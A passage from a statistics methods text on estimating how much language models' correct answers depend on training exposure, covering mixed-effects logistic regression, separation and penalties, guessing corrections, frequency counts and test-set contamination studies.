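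If two models from the same family are that similar, 13 models provide about as much information about language models in general as four unrelated ones. A regression that treats them as 13 independent draws would understate the uncertainty. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) gave each of seven models its own random intercept with no grouping, although six of them formed three pairs, each from one developer. Its results describe those seven models well but are weaker evidence about others. With so few families, it is often better to treat each released model as a fixed effect and draw conclusions only about the models tested.

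Shared training data cause a further problem for tests of memorisation. If all the models trained on the same public web page, every question from that page is a seen item for all of them. Adding more released models then gives no information about how they would have answered if they had not trained on the page.

### Several answers to the same item

Evaluators often ask a language model the same question repeatedly because sampled answers vary. For example, Turkel and colleagues gave every model 16 attempts at each task. These answers are not independent, because a model that has learned the wrong plural of *genus* will probably get most of its 16 attempts at that word wrong.

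The regression needs another random intercept for this, one for each combination of run and noun:

```
(1 | run:item)
```

Barr and colleagues point out that this term can't be estimated with one answer per combination, because its effect can't be distinguished from chance variation. With repeated answers, the term can be estimated, and the regression must include it.

If each of the 20 noun runs gave 16 sampled answers per noun, there would be 64,000 answers in total. With the same accuracies as before, treating all the answers as independent would reduce the standard error from 0.114 to 0.028. But the runs and nouns would be unchanged, so their contributions of 0.018 and 0.011 to the squared standard error would remain. The correct standard error would range from about 0.17, if a run's answers to one noun varied freely between attempts, to about 0.21, if it always gave the same answer.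 Training more runs would reduce the standard error much more than collecting more attempts.

Turkel and colleagues handled repeated attempts in two ways. To compare two models, they calculated each model's success rate on every task and then resampled whole tasks, so 16 attempts at one task did not count as 16 tasks. In their ability model, the number of successes on a task depended only on the tested model's overall ability, two properties of the task and chance, so two models of equal ability should succeed equally often on every task, apart from chance. However, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash were 0.1 percentage points apart overall but differed significantly on 17 of the 84 tasks. For pairs of leading models, chance alone would have produced 0.6 such tasks on average. The intervals from the ability model are therefore probably too narrow, and a random effect for each combination of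 model and task would have widened them.

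## Ceilings, guessing and the choice between log-odds and percentage points

Neural models often answer nearly every seen item correctly, which makes the exposure effect in log-odds unstable. The table keeps the invented runs at 1,400 correct answers out of 2,000 on held-out nouns and changes only the seen nouns:

| Correct on seen nouns | Gap in percentage points | Exposure effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
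| 1,900 of 2,000 | 25 | 2.10 |
| 1,990 of 2,000 | 29.5 | 4.45 |
| 1,999 of 2,000 | 29.95 | 6.75 |
| 2,000 of 2,000 | 30 | infinite |

The second row and the last differ by only ten answers, and a few formatting mistakes could account for them. The gap in percentage points hardly changes between these rows, but the log-odds go from 4.45 to infinity.

### Infinite coefficients

If all 2,000 answers on seen nouns are correct, the exposure effect has no finite best estimate, because a larger effect always makes those answers more probable. The probability that all 2,000 are correct is 0.3% with an effect of 5, 96% with an effect of 10 and 99.97% with an effect of 15.

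Statisticians call this problem separation. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) gives the standard definitions. Separation is complete if some combination of the factors perfectly divides the right answers from the wrong ones. For the nouns, this would mean every seen answer was right and every held-out answer was wrong. If every seen answer is right but some held-out answers are right and others wrong, the separation is quasi-complete, which is enough to make the coefficient infinite.

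When the estimate of a coefficient is infinite, R raises the coefficient step by step until the fit has almost stopped improving, then prints the value it has reached. For the noun data, this would be about 19, with a standard error of more than 200. Kosmidis and Firth give an example from 262 basketball games, in which the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. R estimated the team's strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. A Wald test on these numbers gives no evidence that the two teams differed in strength, although the Spurs had won 13 of their 17 games.

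The signs of an infinite estimate can be less obvious in a mixed model. Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2022), in *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression*, reanalysed an experiment on whether crabs and shrimp protect coral from sea stars. After they left out one unusual observation, as an earlier analysis had done, the true estimates were infinite. Two search methods still reported success and gave 15.88 and 15.37 for the same coefficient, with standard errors of about 10, which look much more believable than a standard error of 845.

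The simplest check is to count the right and wrong answers for each combination of the fixed effects before fitting the model. In the regression with regularity, this gives four pairs of counts, and a zero in any of them makes at least one coefficient infinite. A single noun that every run gets right is harmless, because partial pooling keeps its deviation finite.

### Penalties and priors

Some researchers respond to separation by removing predictors until the software gives a sensible result. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) point out in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* that this usually removes the strongest predictors. In a test of memorisation, it would remove exposure.

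A better remedy is to add a penalty that counts against extreme coefficients. David Firth's version, from 1993, maximises

log-likelihood + ½ log det(XᵀWX)

where X is the table of factors, with one row per answer, and W is a diagonal matrix containing p(1 − p) for each answer, with p its predicted probability of being correct. If the exposure effect goes to infinity, p(1 − p) goes to zero for every seen noun and the penalty term goes to minus infinity, so the best value has to be finite. Kosmidis and Firth prove that this always works for logistic regression, provided that no factor duplicates a combination of the others.

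When exposure is the only factor, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a right answer and half a wrong one to each group. If all 2,000 answers on seen nouns are correct, the odds become 2,000.5/0.5, or 4,001, and the exposure effect is 7.45. With the original 1,900 correct answers, the penalty changes the effect only from 2.10 to 2.09.

The figure of 7.45 depends heavily on the choice of half an answer. A perfect score shows that the effect is large but sets no upper limit on it. A 95% interval from the likelihood-ratio test would run from about 6.1 to infinity, and the lower limit is the more useful number to report. Kosmidis and Firth warn that the usual intervals around a penalised estimate always miss the true effect if it is large enough.

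For mixed models, Sterzinger and Kosmidis add a second penalty that keeps the spread of the random effects away from zero and infinity. They multiply both penalties by 2√(p/n), where p is the number of fixed coefficients and n the number of answers, so the penalties have less effect as the data grow. On the sea star data, their method reduced the estimate from 15.88 to 8.05.

Bayesian priors have a similar effect. Gelman and colleagues recommend a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, with its centre at zero and a scale of 2.5. They reason that a change of 5 in log-odds raises a probability from 0.01 to 0.50, and that larger effects are rare. In one of their examples, none of the Black respondents to a 1964 election survey supported the Republican candidate. The prior gave a stable estimate for that year and left the estimates for other elections almost unchanged.

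Effects above 5 may be less rare in neural models. A run that goes from a 5% chance of producing *oxen* to a 99.9% chance has gained 9.9 in log-odds. Heavy tails allow for this, but they have a cost. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) examines when the Cauchy prior leaves a coefficient without a posterior mean under separation. A researcher can report the posterior median instead, or use a prior with somewhat lighter tails. In the R package brms, this could be a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom:

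```
brm(correct ~ seen_c + (1 + seen_c | item) + (1 + seen_c | run),
    family = bernoulli(), data = answers,
    prior = prior(student_t(7, 0, 2.5), class = "b"))
```

In *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data*, Kimball, Shantz and colleagues (2018) tried Bayesian models on two datasets that lme4 had failed to fit. In one, 20 German speakers saw pictures and pressed buttons according to the grammatical gender and first sound of each noun, giving 15,360 answers. Average accuracy was between 97.1% and 99.7% in every condition, and some people made no mistakes in some conditions. lme4 did not converge even with a single random intercept. A Bayesian model with Cauchy priors converged with all the intended random effects, and none of their spreads was close to zero.

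Kimball and colleagues conclude that quasi-separation was the "likely culprit". The evidence for this is indirect, because the Bayesian model also used a different fitting method. On their second dataset, in which 94 people marked stressed syllables, lme4 was close to converging after a day, and they accept that a much longer run might have succeeded. Their practical advice is still sound, because a failure to converge doesn't show that the random effects are unnecessary.

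Default priors need checking too. Sterzinger and Kosmidis fitted the sea star data with blme, a package that adds priors to lme4. With normal priors, the estimated difference between coral with no protectors and coral with both was 4.73 or 5.75, depending on which group was the baseline. In simulations, the default priors pulled estimates too far towards zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely. A researcher should therefore refit the model with a wider and a narrower prior and report how much the exposure effect changes.

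### Using the probability of the correct answer

A neural model usually gives a probability to each possible answer, and a researcher can analyse that probability instead of scoring the answer as right or wrong. Two runs that both produce *lamps* may give it probabilities of 0.60 and 0.999, and right-or-wrong scoring discards this difference. The researcher can fit an ordinary linear mixed model to the log-odds of these probabilities, where separation cannot occur.

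Using probabilities instead of accuracy changes what the test measures. If training on *lamp* raises the probability of *lamps* from 0.70 to 0.99, the exposure effect is 3.7 in log-odds. But a run that always gives its most probable answer would have been right both times, so the prediction isn't memorised even though exposure clearly had an effect. Extreme probabilities can also dominate the results, because a rise from 0.999 to 0.99999 adds 4.6 to the log-odds, more than the rise from 0.70 to 0.99. Probabilities are a good supplement when accuracy is near 100%, but they can't replace accuracy in a claim about how many correct answers depended on exposure.

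### When the two scales disagree

Log-odds and percentage points can rank the same two models differently. Suppose that two new invented models have these accuracies:

| | Seen | Held out | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 8 | 1.69 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 20 | 0.98 |

Model B has the larger gap in percentage points, but model A has the larger gap in log-odds. Model A could not have gained more than 10 points, because it already got 90% right without exposure. Exposure removed four fifths of model A's errors but only half of model B's.

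Percentage points are the right scale for forecasting how much accuracy will fall on new items or counting the correct answers that depended on exposure. By the bounds derived earlier, 8% to 10% of model A's correct answers on seen items were memorised, compared with 25% to 50% of model B's. Log-odds are better for testing whether exposure multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for items or models with different baseline accuracies.

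Neither scale directly measures how strongly a model has stored an item. Loftus (1978) made this argument about human memory in *On interpretation of interactions*. In Loftus's hypothetical experiment, people's recall falls between 5 and 20 seconds after studying, and it falls by more percentage points in one condition than in another. The larger drop doesn't show that people forget faster in that condition, because accuracy only reflects the quality of the stored information, and nobody knows the exact relationship between the two. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship. Forgetting was faster in the condition with the larger drop under two of them, equally fast in both conditions under another, and slower under the last.

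If one model's range of accuracies contains another's, the first model has the larger gap on every scale that preserves the order of the accuracies. For example, if model A had scored 0.55 on held-out items instead of 0.90, its range from 0.55 to 0.98 would contain model B's range from 0.60 to 0.80, and model A would have the larger gap on any such scale.

For the same reason, an interaction may exist on only one scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes it disappear. *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* (Karlson, Popham and Holm, 2021) gives an example with simulated data, in which a factor raises the probability of an outcome from 20% to 40% in one group and from 90% to 96% in another. The effect is 20 points in the first group and 6 in the second, but the odds ratio is 2.67 in both. Conversely,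 increases from 50% to 60% and from 89% to 99% are both 10 points, but they are 0.41 and 2.50 in log-odds.

Anyone who claims that exposure matters more for one architecture than another should therefore state the scale and give all four accuracies. Limits for equivalence tests should also be chosen with the scale in mind. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a guide to analysing language models that grade other models' answers, mentions a common convention that treats effects between −0.18 and 0.18 in log-odds as negligible. An effect of 0.18 would raise an accuracy of 70% by 3.6 percentage points but an accuracy of 98% by only 0.3.

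### The typical noun and the average over nouns

Statisticians call the exposure effect from a mixed model a conditional effect, because it applies to a given noun in a given run. The 2.10 from the simple regression is an averaged, or marginal, effect, and it is smaller because exposure adds few correct answers for nouns that are already easy. A standard approximation for logistic models is

conditional effect ≈ averaged effect × √(1 + 0.346 × σ²)

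where σ² is the total variance of the random intercepts for nouns and runs. If σ² is 4, the square root is 1.54, and an averaged effect of 2.10 corresponds to a conditional effect of about 3.24. The approximation is less accurate near 100%. Averaging over the normal distribution by computer shows that a conditional effect of 3.04, with an intercept of 1.38, gives average accuracies of 70% and 95%.

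With these values, the nouns differ greatly in how much they gain:

| Combined deviation of noun and run | Held out | Seen | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 (easy) | 96.7% | 99.8% | 3 |
| 0 (typical) | 80.0% | 98.8% | 19 |
| −2 (hard) | 35.1% | 91.9% | 57 |
| Average over all deviations | 70.0% | 95.0% | 25 |

The effect is 3.04 in log-odds in each of the first three rows, so the individual effects average 3.04, but the log-odds of the two average accuracies differ by only 2.10. Percentage points avoid this mismatch because the average of the individual gains equals the gain in average accuracy. Statisticians therefore call differences in probability collapsible, and *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions* explains which other measures share this property.

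The averaged log-odds effect also depends on the choice of nouns. If a researcher added very easy and very hard nouns to the list, the simple regression would give a smaller effect even if exposure still added 3.04 for every noun. Two studies with different lists can therefore report different averaged effects for identical models.

To convert a mixed model's results into percentage points, the researcher has to average over the random effects, as *Creation of Interpretable Summary Measures in Displaying Results from Mixed-effects Logit Models* points out. Setting the deviations to zero describes only the typical noun and would give a gap of 19 points instead of 25. In R, `plogis` turns log-odds into probabilities, so a short simulation is enough:

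```
u <- rnorm(100000, mean = 0, sd = 2)
mean(plogis(1.38 + 3.04 + u)) - mean(plogis(1.38 + u))
```

The result is about 0.25. If the model has random slopes, the simulation must also draw them and add them to the log-odds for seen nouns.

An interval requires repeating the calculation with many plausible sets of coefficients and standard deviations. These can be draws from a Bayesian model's posterior distribution, or estimates from refitting the model to simulated data (a bootstrap). *Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Binary Outcomes with Correlated Random Effects* (2020) uses posterior draws in this way to study reoffending in Canada. If the middle 95% of the calculated gaps in the invented example ran from 22 to 28 points, the report would read "25 points (95% interval 22 to 28)".

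Which effect to report depends on the purpose. *Analyzing Incomplete Discrete Longitudinal Clinical Trial Data* makes the same point about this choice in medicine. A user who wants to know how accurate a model will be on a new list of nouns needs the averaged gap in percentage points, while a researcher studying how exposure changes the odds for a particular noun needs the conditional effect.

### Correct answers by luck

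In the invented runs, the model writes out each plural, so it can hardly get one right by chance. In a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives about 25%, which is what Singh's models scored on held-out tasks. Correct guesses are neither memorised nor generalised in any useful sense, although the counterfactual definition would count one as generalised if the model would also have guessed right when trained without the item.

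The usual correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If k is the share of items it knows and g is the chance of a lucky guess, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × g, so k = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

With four options, g is 0.25. Suppose that another set of invented models takes a multiple-choice test:

| | Accuracy | Known | Lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen items | 85% | 80% | 5% |
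| Held-out items | 55% | 40% | 15% |

With four options, correcting for guessing always multiplies the accuracy gap between seen and held-out items by 4/3, so the gap grows from 30 percentage points to 40. The uncorrected gap understates the exposure effect because the models guess more often on held-out items and so get more of them right by luck.

Real models often break the assumption of all-or-nothing knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of guessing right, and the formula counts a third of such items as known. A tempting wrong option can instead make k negative. If *oxes* is one of the choices, a model may pick it nearly every time, so its accuracy on *ox* falls below 25%. Models may also favour one position in the list, so the researcher should put the correct answer in each position equally often.

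The same correction can go into the regression as a guessing floor:

P(correct) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−η))

where η = β₀ + β₁ × seen + uᵢ + vⱼ. The probability can't fall below g, and β₁ is now the effect of exposure on the log-odds of knowing the answer. brms can fit this model, here with random slopes as well:

```
brm(bf(correct ~ 0.25 + 0.75 * inv_logit(eta),
       eta ~ seen + (1 + seen | item) + (1 + seen | run), nl = TRUE),
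    family = bernoulli(link = "identity"), data = answers,
    prior = prior(normal(0, 5), nlpar = "eta"))
```

The floor matters most when accuracy is low. Suppose exposure raises accuracy from 55% to 85% on easy items and from 28% to 40% on hard ones. Ignoring differences between nouns and runs, an ordinary logistic regression gives effects of 1.53 and 0.54 in log-odds, which looks like a strong interaction between exposure and difficulty. After correcting for guessing, the share of known items rises from 40% to 80% for easy items and from 4% to 20% for hard ones. Both increases are 1.79 in log-odds, so the interaction came entirely from guessing.

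This model assumes that the chance of a lucky guess is the same for every item and run, whether the item was seen or held out. The chance could easily differ between seen and held-out items, since training on an item might help a neural model rule out some wrong options without teaching it the right one. The regression would then treat this partial knowledge as complete knowledge of fewer items. Estimating g from the data instead of fixing it at 0.25 requires many items that the neural models almost never know. A more direct check is to show them the options without the question. If they score well above 25%, the options reveal some of the answers and the floor is too low.

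## Measuring exposure by degree

The noun regressions record only whether a noun was seen in training. That works for small models trained on a list of nouns, but not for a language model pretrained on a large part of the web. Its training data probably contain *lamps*, *oxen* and even *genera* many times, so "seen" would be 1 in nearly every row and the regression couldn't estimate its effect. The nouns still differ greatly in how often they occur, so a researcher can use their frequency instead.

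### Counts and log counts

If the raw count goes into the regression, each further occurrence adds the same amount to the log-odds, so the 1,001st occurrence helps as much as the second. This is implausible, and a few very common words would dominate the estimate. Researchers therefore usually take the logarithm of the count:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(count) + uᵢ + vⱼ

The slope β₁ is now the change in log-odds for each tenfold increase in the count. If β₁ is 0.5, each tenfold increase multiplies the odds by 1.65. A noun with a 50% chance of a correct answer at 10 occurrences would have a 62% chance at 100 and a 73% chance at 1,000.

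The logarithm of zero doesn't exist, so many researchers add 1 to every count first. This forces the first occurrence to help exactly as much as going from one occurrence to three. If some items have a count of zero, it is better to keep the old variable alongside the new one:

```
answers$log_count <- log10(pmax(answers$count, 1))
glmer(correct ~ seen + log_count + (1 | item) +
        (1 + seen + log_count | run),
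      family = binomial, data = answers)
```

The coefficient of `seen` is then the effect of the first occurrence, and the coefficient of `log_count` is the effect of each tenfold increase in the count after that.

The researcher also has to decide what to count. Searching for *oxen* is easy, but a text can state a fact in many ways, and an exact search misses paraphrases. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the main subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. When they checked documents for 300 questions by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

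If 40% of the counted documents were irrelevant for every question, all the log counts would be too high by the same amount and the slope would not change. If the share varies from question to question, the estimated slope will usually be too shallow.

The language model BLOOM-176B answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The log-odds of a correct answer therefore rose by at least 1.30 over three tenfold increases in documents, an average of at least 0.43 per tenfold increase.

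### Frequent items may be easier

This slope measures the effect of exposure only if common and rare items are otherwise equally hard. Common facts may be simpler, and common nouns may have more related nouns with similar plurals. Item intercepts don't solve this problem, for the same reason they don't solve it when the split between seen and held-out items is fixed. Comparing models trained on different text collections would help if an item were common in one collection and rare in another, but this seldom happens. Kandpal's group counted the relevant documents for each question in five large collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between collections.

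One of two checks on whether rare questions were simply harder looked at how well people answered them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas the models did worst on these. But the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how hard the facts are to learn.

In a second, more direct check, Kandpal and colleagues chose 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted all the relevant documents and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. Compared with a model trained on everything, it did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents and only slightly worse on those that had few. This is good evidence that the documents mattered. However, the deletions removed about 30% of the training data, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. The researchers tried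 to allow for this by looking only at the affected questions, but shorter training would lower accuracy on those too. They could have measured that effect by also comparing the models on questions whose documents had not been deleted.

Wei and colleagues randomly gave each inserted text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, so the slope measures the effect of the number of copies separately from the difficulty of the text. Their results also show that the number of copies isn't a complete measure of exposure. Models memorised a text less well from the same number of copies when the rest of the training data was five times as large. The final model had not memorised the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter of training, and it memorised more when they came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. A regression that combines models with different training data should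 therefore include the size of the data and, if possible, the timing of the copies.

The slope can be negative. Wei's group inserted some WinoGrande questions, which test common sense, into the training data in multiple-choice form, then tested models on the same questions rewritten as sentences with a gap. More copies sometimes led to lower accuracy.

### "Radio and television" or "television and radio"

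English speakers say *bread and butter* far more often than *butter and bread*, although both are grammatical. They could have memorised the usual order or be following general tendencies, such as putting short words before long ones. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested which of these explains language models' preferences, using 594 such expressions and eight models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters.

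For each expression, they calculated the probability that a model gives to each order after the words "Next item:". The outcome in their regression was the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with the alphabetical order on top. There were three predictors:

- The observed preference is the share of the expression's occurrences in Google's n-gram collection that are in alphabetical order. It stands for the model's experience.
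- The abstract preference is the share that an earlier statistical model predicts from general constraints of sound and meaning, without using the expression's frequency.
- The overall frequency is the logarithm of the number of occurrences in both orders together.

The researchers fitted a separate Bayesian linear regression for each language model:

log-odds of alphabetical order = b₀ + b₁ × abstract + b₂ × observed + b₃ × frequency + b₄ × (frequency × abstract) + b₅ × (frequency × observed)

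It has no random effects, and each language model contributes only one value per expression. Both preferences run from −0.5 to 0.5, so their coefficients are directly comparable. The main results, with 95% intervals, were:

| Model | Observed preference | Abstract preference | Observed × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.62 (3.66 to 5.59) | −0.52 (−1.81 to 0.69) | 0.96 (0.49 to 1.43) |
| GPT-2 XL | 5.34 (4.45 to 6.25) | −0.89 (−2.17 to 0.29) | 1.01 (0.59 to 1.43) |
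| OLMo 1B | 4.36 (3.58 to 5.12) | 0.69 (−0.33 to 1.79) | 0.81 (0.44 to 1.17) |
| OLMo 7B | 5.37 (4.67 to 6.08) | −0.86 (−1.88 to 0.11) | 0.70 (0.37 to 1.04) |
| Llama-2 7B | 3.07 (1.81 to 4.31) | 1.11 (−0.40 to 2.91) | 0.23 (−0.33 to 0.78) |
| Llama-2 13B | 5.25 (4.46 to 6.05) | 0.32 (−0.72 to 1.38) | 0.72 (0.34 to 1.09) |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.64 (4.75 to 6.54) | 0.23 (−0.92 to 1.42) | 0.60 (0.18 to 1.03) |
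| Llama-3 70B | 5.00 (4.49 to 5.52) | 0.10 (−0.63 to 0.85) | 0.65 (0.41 to 0.89) |

For an expression of average frequency, Llama-3 70B's odds of preferring the alphabetical order are about 148 times as high if the expression always occurs in that order as if it never does. The effect of the observed preference is stronger for common expressions in every model except Llama-2 7B, where the interval includes zero. The interval for the abstract preference includes zero in all eight models. People, by contrast, rely mainly on the general tendencies when an expression is rare.

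Houghton and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that experience with each expression "exclusively" drives the models' preferences. For Llama-3 70B, the interval rules out an abstract effect above 0.85, far below the 5.00 for experience. But for Llama-2 7B it extends to 2.91, almost as large as the estimated effect of experience. The models had also probably seen most of these expressions. As Houghton and colleagues acknowledge, a model may have learned the general tendencies but not use them for expressions it has seen. Testing for this would require expressions with a count of zero.

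A preference calculated from counts also doesn't show how many occurrences it is based on. An expression found three times, always in the same order, has an observed preference of 100%, as does one found 3,000 times in the same order. In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate the two cases by adding half an occurrence to each order, which gives 87.5% and 99.98%. They tested six models on 75 pairs of concepts in each of eight languages. The models often preferred the more common order, but they matched the strength of the preference less well.

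### Frequency effects on regular words

Exposure can affect a model's answers even when a word follows a regular pattern. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-J, a model with public training data, turns adjectives into nouns with *-ness* or *-ity*. Adjectives in *-ish* almost always take *-ness*, as in *selfishness*, while those in *-ive* vary. The researchers measured how much more probable GPT-J found the form that occurred in its training data than the form that did not. For all ten kinds of adjective, this difference was larger for forms that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred at most 10 times. Frequency mattered most where the two endings competed, so count and regularity interacted.

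Hofmann's group concludes that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy with stored words rather than by applying a rule. The frequency effect suggests that GPT-J stores information about regular words. But a model could store *selfishness* and also have a general tendency to add *-ness* after *-ish*, just as Du's addition models combined correct arithmetic with memorised errors. On invented adjectives ending in *-ive*, the best analogy model agreed with 69% of GPT-J's choices and the best rule model with 66%, only a small difference. The gap was wider for *-ous* (70% and 66%).

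### Which count to use for spoken nouns

A model may learn about *dog* from *dogs*, so a count of the exact word may be too narrow. Merkx, Scholten and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling word learning and recognition using visually grounded speech*, included both the exact count and a broader one in the same regression. They trained networks to match photographs with spoken descriptions, using 20 random initialisations for each of two designs. They played each network 50 common nouns as isolated words, in the singular and the plural where possible. Each word's score was the number of the network's ten top-ranked photographs that showed the right object.

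The regression was a mixed model for the number of successes out of ten, of a type (beta-binomial) that allows the ten results to vary together. It had random intercepts for lemmas and for the 20 initialisations. The predictors included the log count of the exact word in the training descriptions and the log count of its lemma, which covers all its forms. Merkx's group standardised both, so each coefficient gives the effect of an increase of one standard deviation:

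| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log lemma count | 1.98 | 0.70 | 0.005 |
| Log word count | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

A one-standard-deviation increase in the log lemma count therefore multiplied the odds of retrieving a correct photograph by about 7, while the count of the exact form had no clear effect. The networks probably learned about *dog* from *dogs*. However, objects that are common in the training descriptions are probably also common in the test photographs, which makes them easier to retrieve by chance. Untrained networks scored about 14%, and the regression had no predictor for the number of test photographs showing each object, so the coefficient of 1.98 may overstate the effect of exposure.

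The researchers first tried a regression with every random slope the design allowed, but it did not converge, even without correlations between the random effects. They then fitted two simpler regressions, one with slopes for lemmas and one with slopes for initialisations. The second gave a singular fit, so they removed three of its slopes, and a regression combining the remaining slopes from both converged. In a second experiment, where the networks received words one sound at a time, they had to remove all the slopes for initialisations and two of those for lemmas.

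### Thousands of copies of a mathematics test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, varied exposure over a much wider range. They trained language models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. The models, which had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, had to write out their solutions. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as those trained without the test. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to nearly their maximum.

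The gains came from memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, every model scored between 0% and 0.04%, even after training on 316 copies.

Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, although the copies were a smaller part of their training data. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the test has about 1.4 million tokens. If the copies count towards that total, 100 copies of the test made up about a fifth of the smallest model's data but only 2% of the largest model's. Training for longer on new text weakened the effect of the copies, as Wei's group also found.

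The regression line on the log-odds scale is an S-shaped curve in percentages, so it can represent a sharp rise. But it can't be flat, then steep, then flat again on the log-odds scale. The table shows invented scores with roughly the shape that Schaeffer's group found, and the best-fitting logistic regression on log count:

| Copies | Correct | Predicted by the regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
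| 3 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 2% | 4% |
| 32 | 10% | 25% |
| 100 | 90% | 72% |
| 316 | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 99% |

The regression gives a slope of about 4 for each tenfold increase in copies. In the invented data, going from 1 copy to 10 adds nothing to the log-odds, going from 10 to 100 adds 6.1, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.7. A researcher who had tested only up to 10 copies would have found no effect.

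Part of the reason for the jump is that a long solution needs many correct tokens in a row. A model that picks the right token 95% of the time almost never gets through 200 tokens without an error. At 99% it succeeds 13% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 82% of the time. A steady improvement on single tokens can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability of the correct solutions rose from the first copy onward. They estimated that a single copy let almost all the models predict the solutions better than a model of any size could after training on the uncontaminated text.

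With only a few different counts, the simplest remedy is to give each its own coefficient. With many, a researcher can replace the straight line with a smooth curve whose shape the software estimates:

```
brm(correct ~ s(log_count) + (1 | item) + (1 | run),
    family = bernoulli(), data = answers)
```

*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first fits a straight line in log frequency, with a random intercept for each phrase. It then fits smooth curves that can also vary between a model's layers.

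Neither remedy makes up for a shortage of runs. Schaeffer's group trained only one model for each combination of size and number of copies. The jump near 100 copies is too large for this to matter, but smaller differences between neighbouring counts could be due to the random seed.

### Partial pooling in language models

A count for one item also leaves out what the model learned from similar items. Mixed regressions borrow from similar items through partial pooling, and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, asks whether language models do the same when they predict the next word in a rare context. For an average, the standard formula is

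estimate = w × (average in this context) + (1 − w) × (average in similar contexts), with w = (n/σ²) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here n is the number of observations in this context, σ² is the variance of single observations, and τ² is the variance between contexts. Suppose that a word follows 70% of the time in similar contexts, with σ² = 0.21 and τ² = 0.04. If this context occurred twice and the word followed both times, the estimate is 78%, and if it occurred 50 times and the word followed every time, the estimate is 97%.

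Kapatsinski trained GPT-2 further on small artificial languages. Each sentence had one of 110 new words, then X or Y, then A or B. The chance of A depended on both the first word and whether X or Y followed it. GPT-2 made up to 50 passes (epochs) through the same 1,000 sentences, and Kapatsinski repeated the experiment on 50 such datasets. For comparison, Kapatsinski also fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression to the same sentences.

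After one epoch, GPT-2 had learned the difference between X and Y, but its predictions did not yet depend on the first word, so it borrowed even more than the regression did. By epoch 20, its predictions depended mostly on what had followed each particular first word. It borrowed more for rare first words than for common ones, as the regression did, but this difference shrank and was no longer significant by epoch 40. Its predictions were closest to the true probabilities at epoch 11 and then became worse. Repeating the same sentences adds no new evidence, but GPT-2 came to weight a few observations of a rare word as if there had been many.

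The languages were built to suit a mixed regression, so it isn't surprising that the regression fitted them better than GPT-2 did at every stage. Borrowing may also fade at a different rate in ordinary text. Still, the result suggests that how to interpret a count depends on the stage of training. After one epoch, a correct prediction for a rare word is mostly generalised from similar contexts, while after 20 epochs it depends much more on the sentences containing that word. A regression that combines checkpoints should therefore let the effect of the count vary with the amount of training. It may also need a count for related items, like the lemma count in the speech study.

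### Memorisers that seem to learn general classes first

Models borrow less as training goes on, so their learning curves can seem to show a move from general patterns to single items. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, interpreted GPT-2's learning of verbs this way. They compared the model's next-word predictions after verbs of giving, such as *give* and *sell*, with those after verbs of motion, such as *go* and *walk*. The two classes became distinguishable about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ from each other. For two other classes, both changes came at the same time. In a simple model based on word counts, single verbs diverged first. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction.

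Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that a learner with no abstraction at all can produce the same curves. Their simulated learners treat every verb separately and estimate the probability of each following word as

(times the word followed this verb + k) / (observations of this verb + k × vocabulary size)

The constant k controls how cautious the learner is. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, suppose a word has followed a verb twice in ten observations. If k is 0.01, the estimate is already 10%, but if k is 1, it is only 0.3%. The researchers applied the same tests as Jian and Manning to 71 artificial verbs in two classes:

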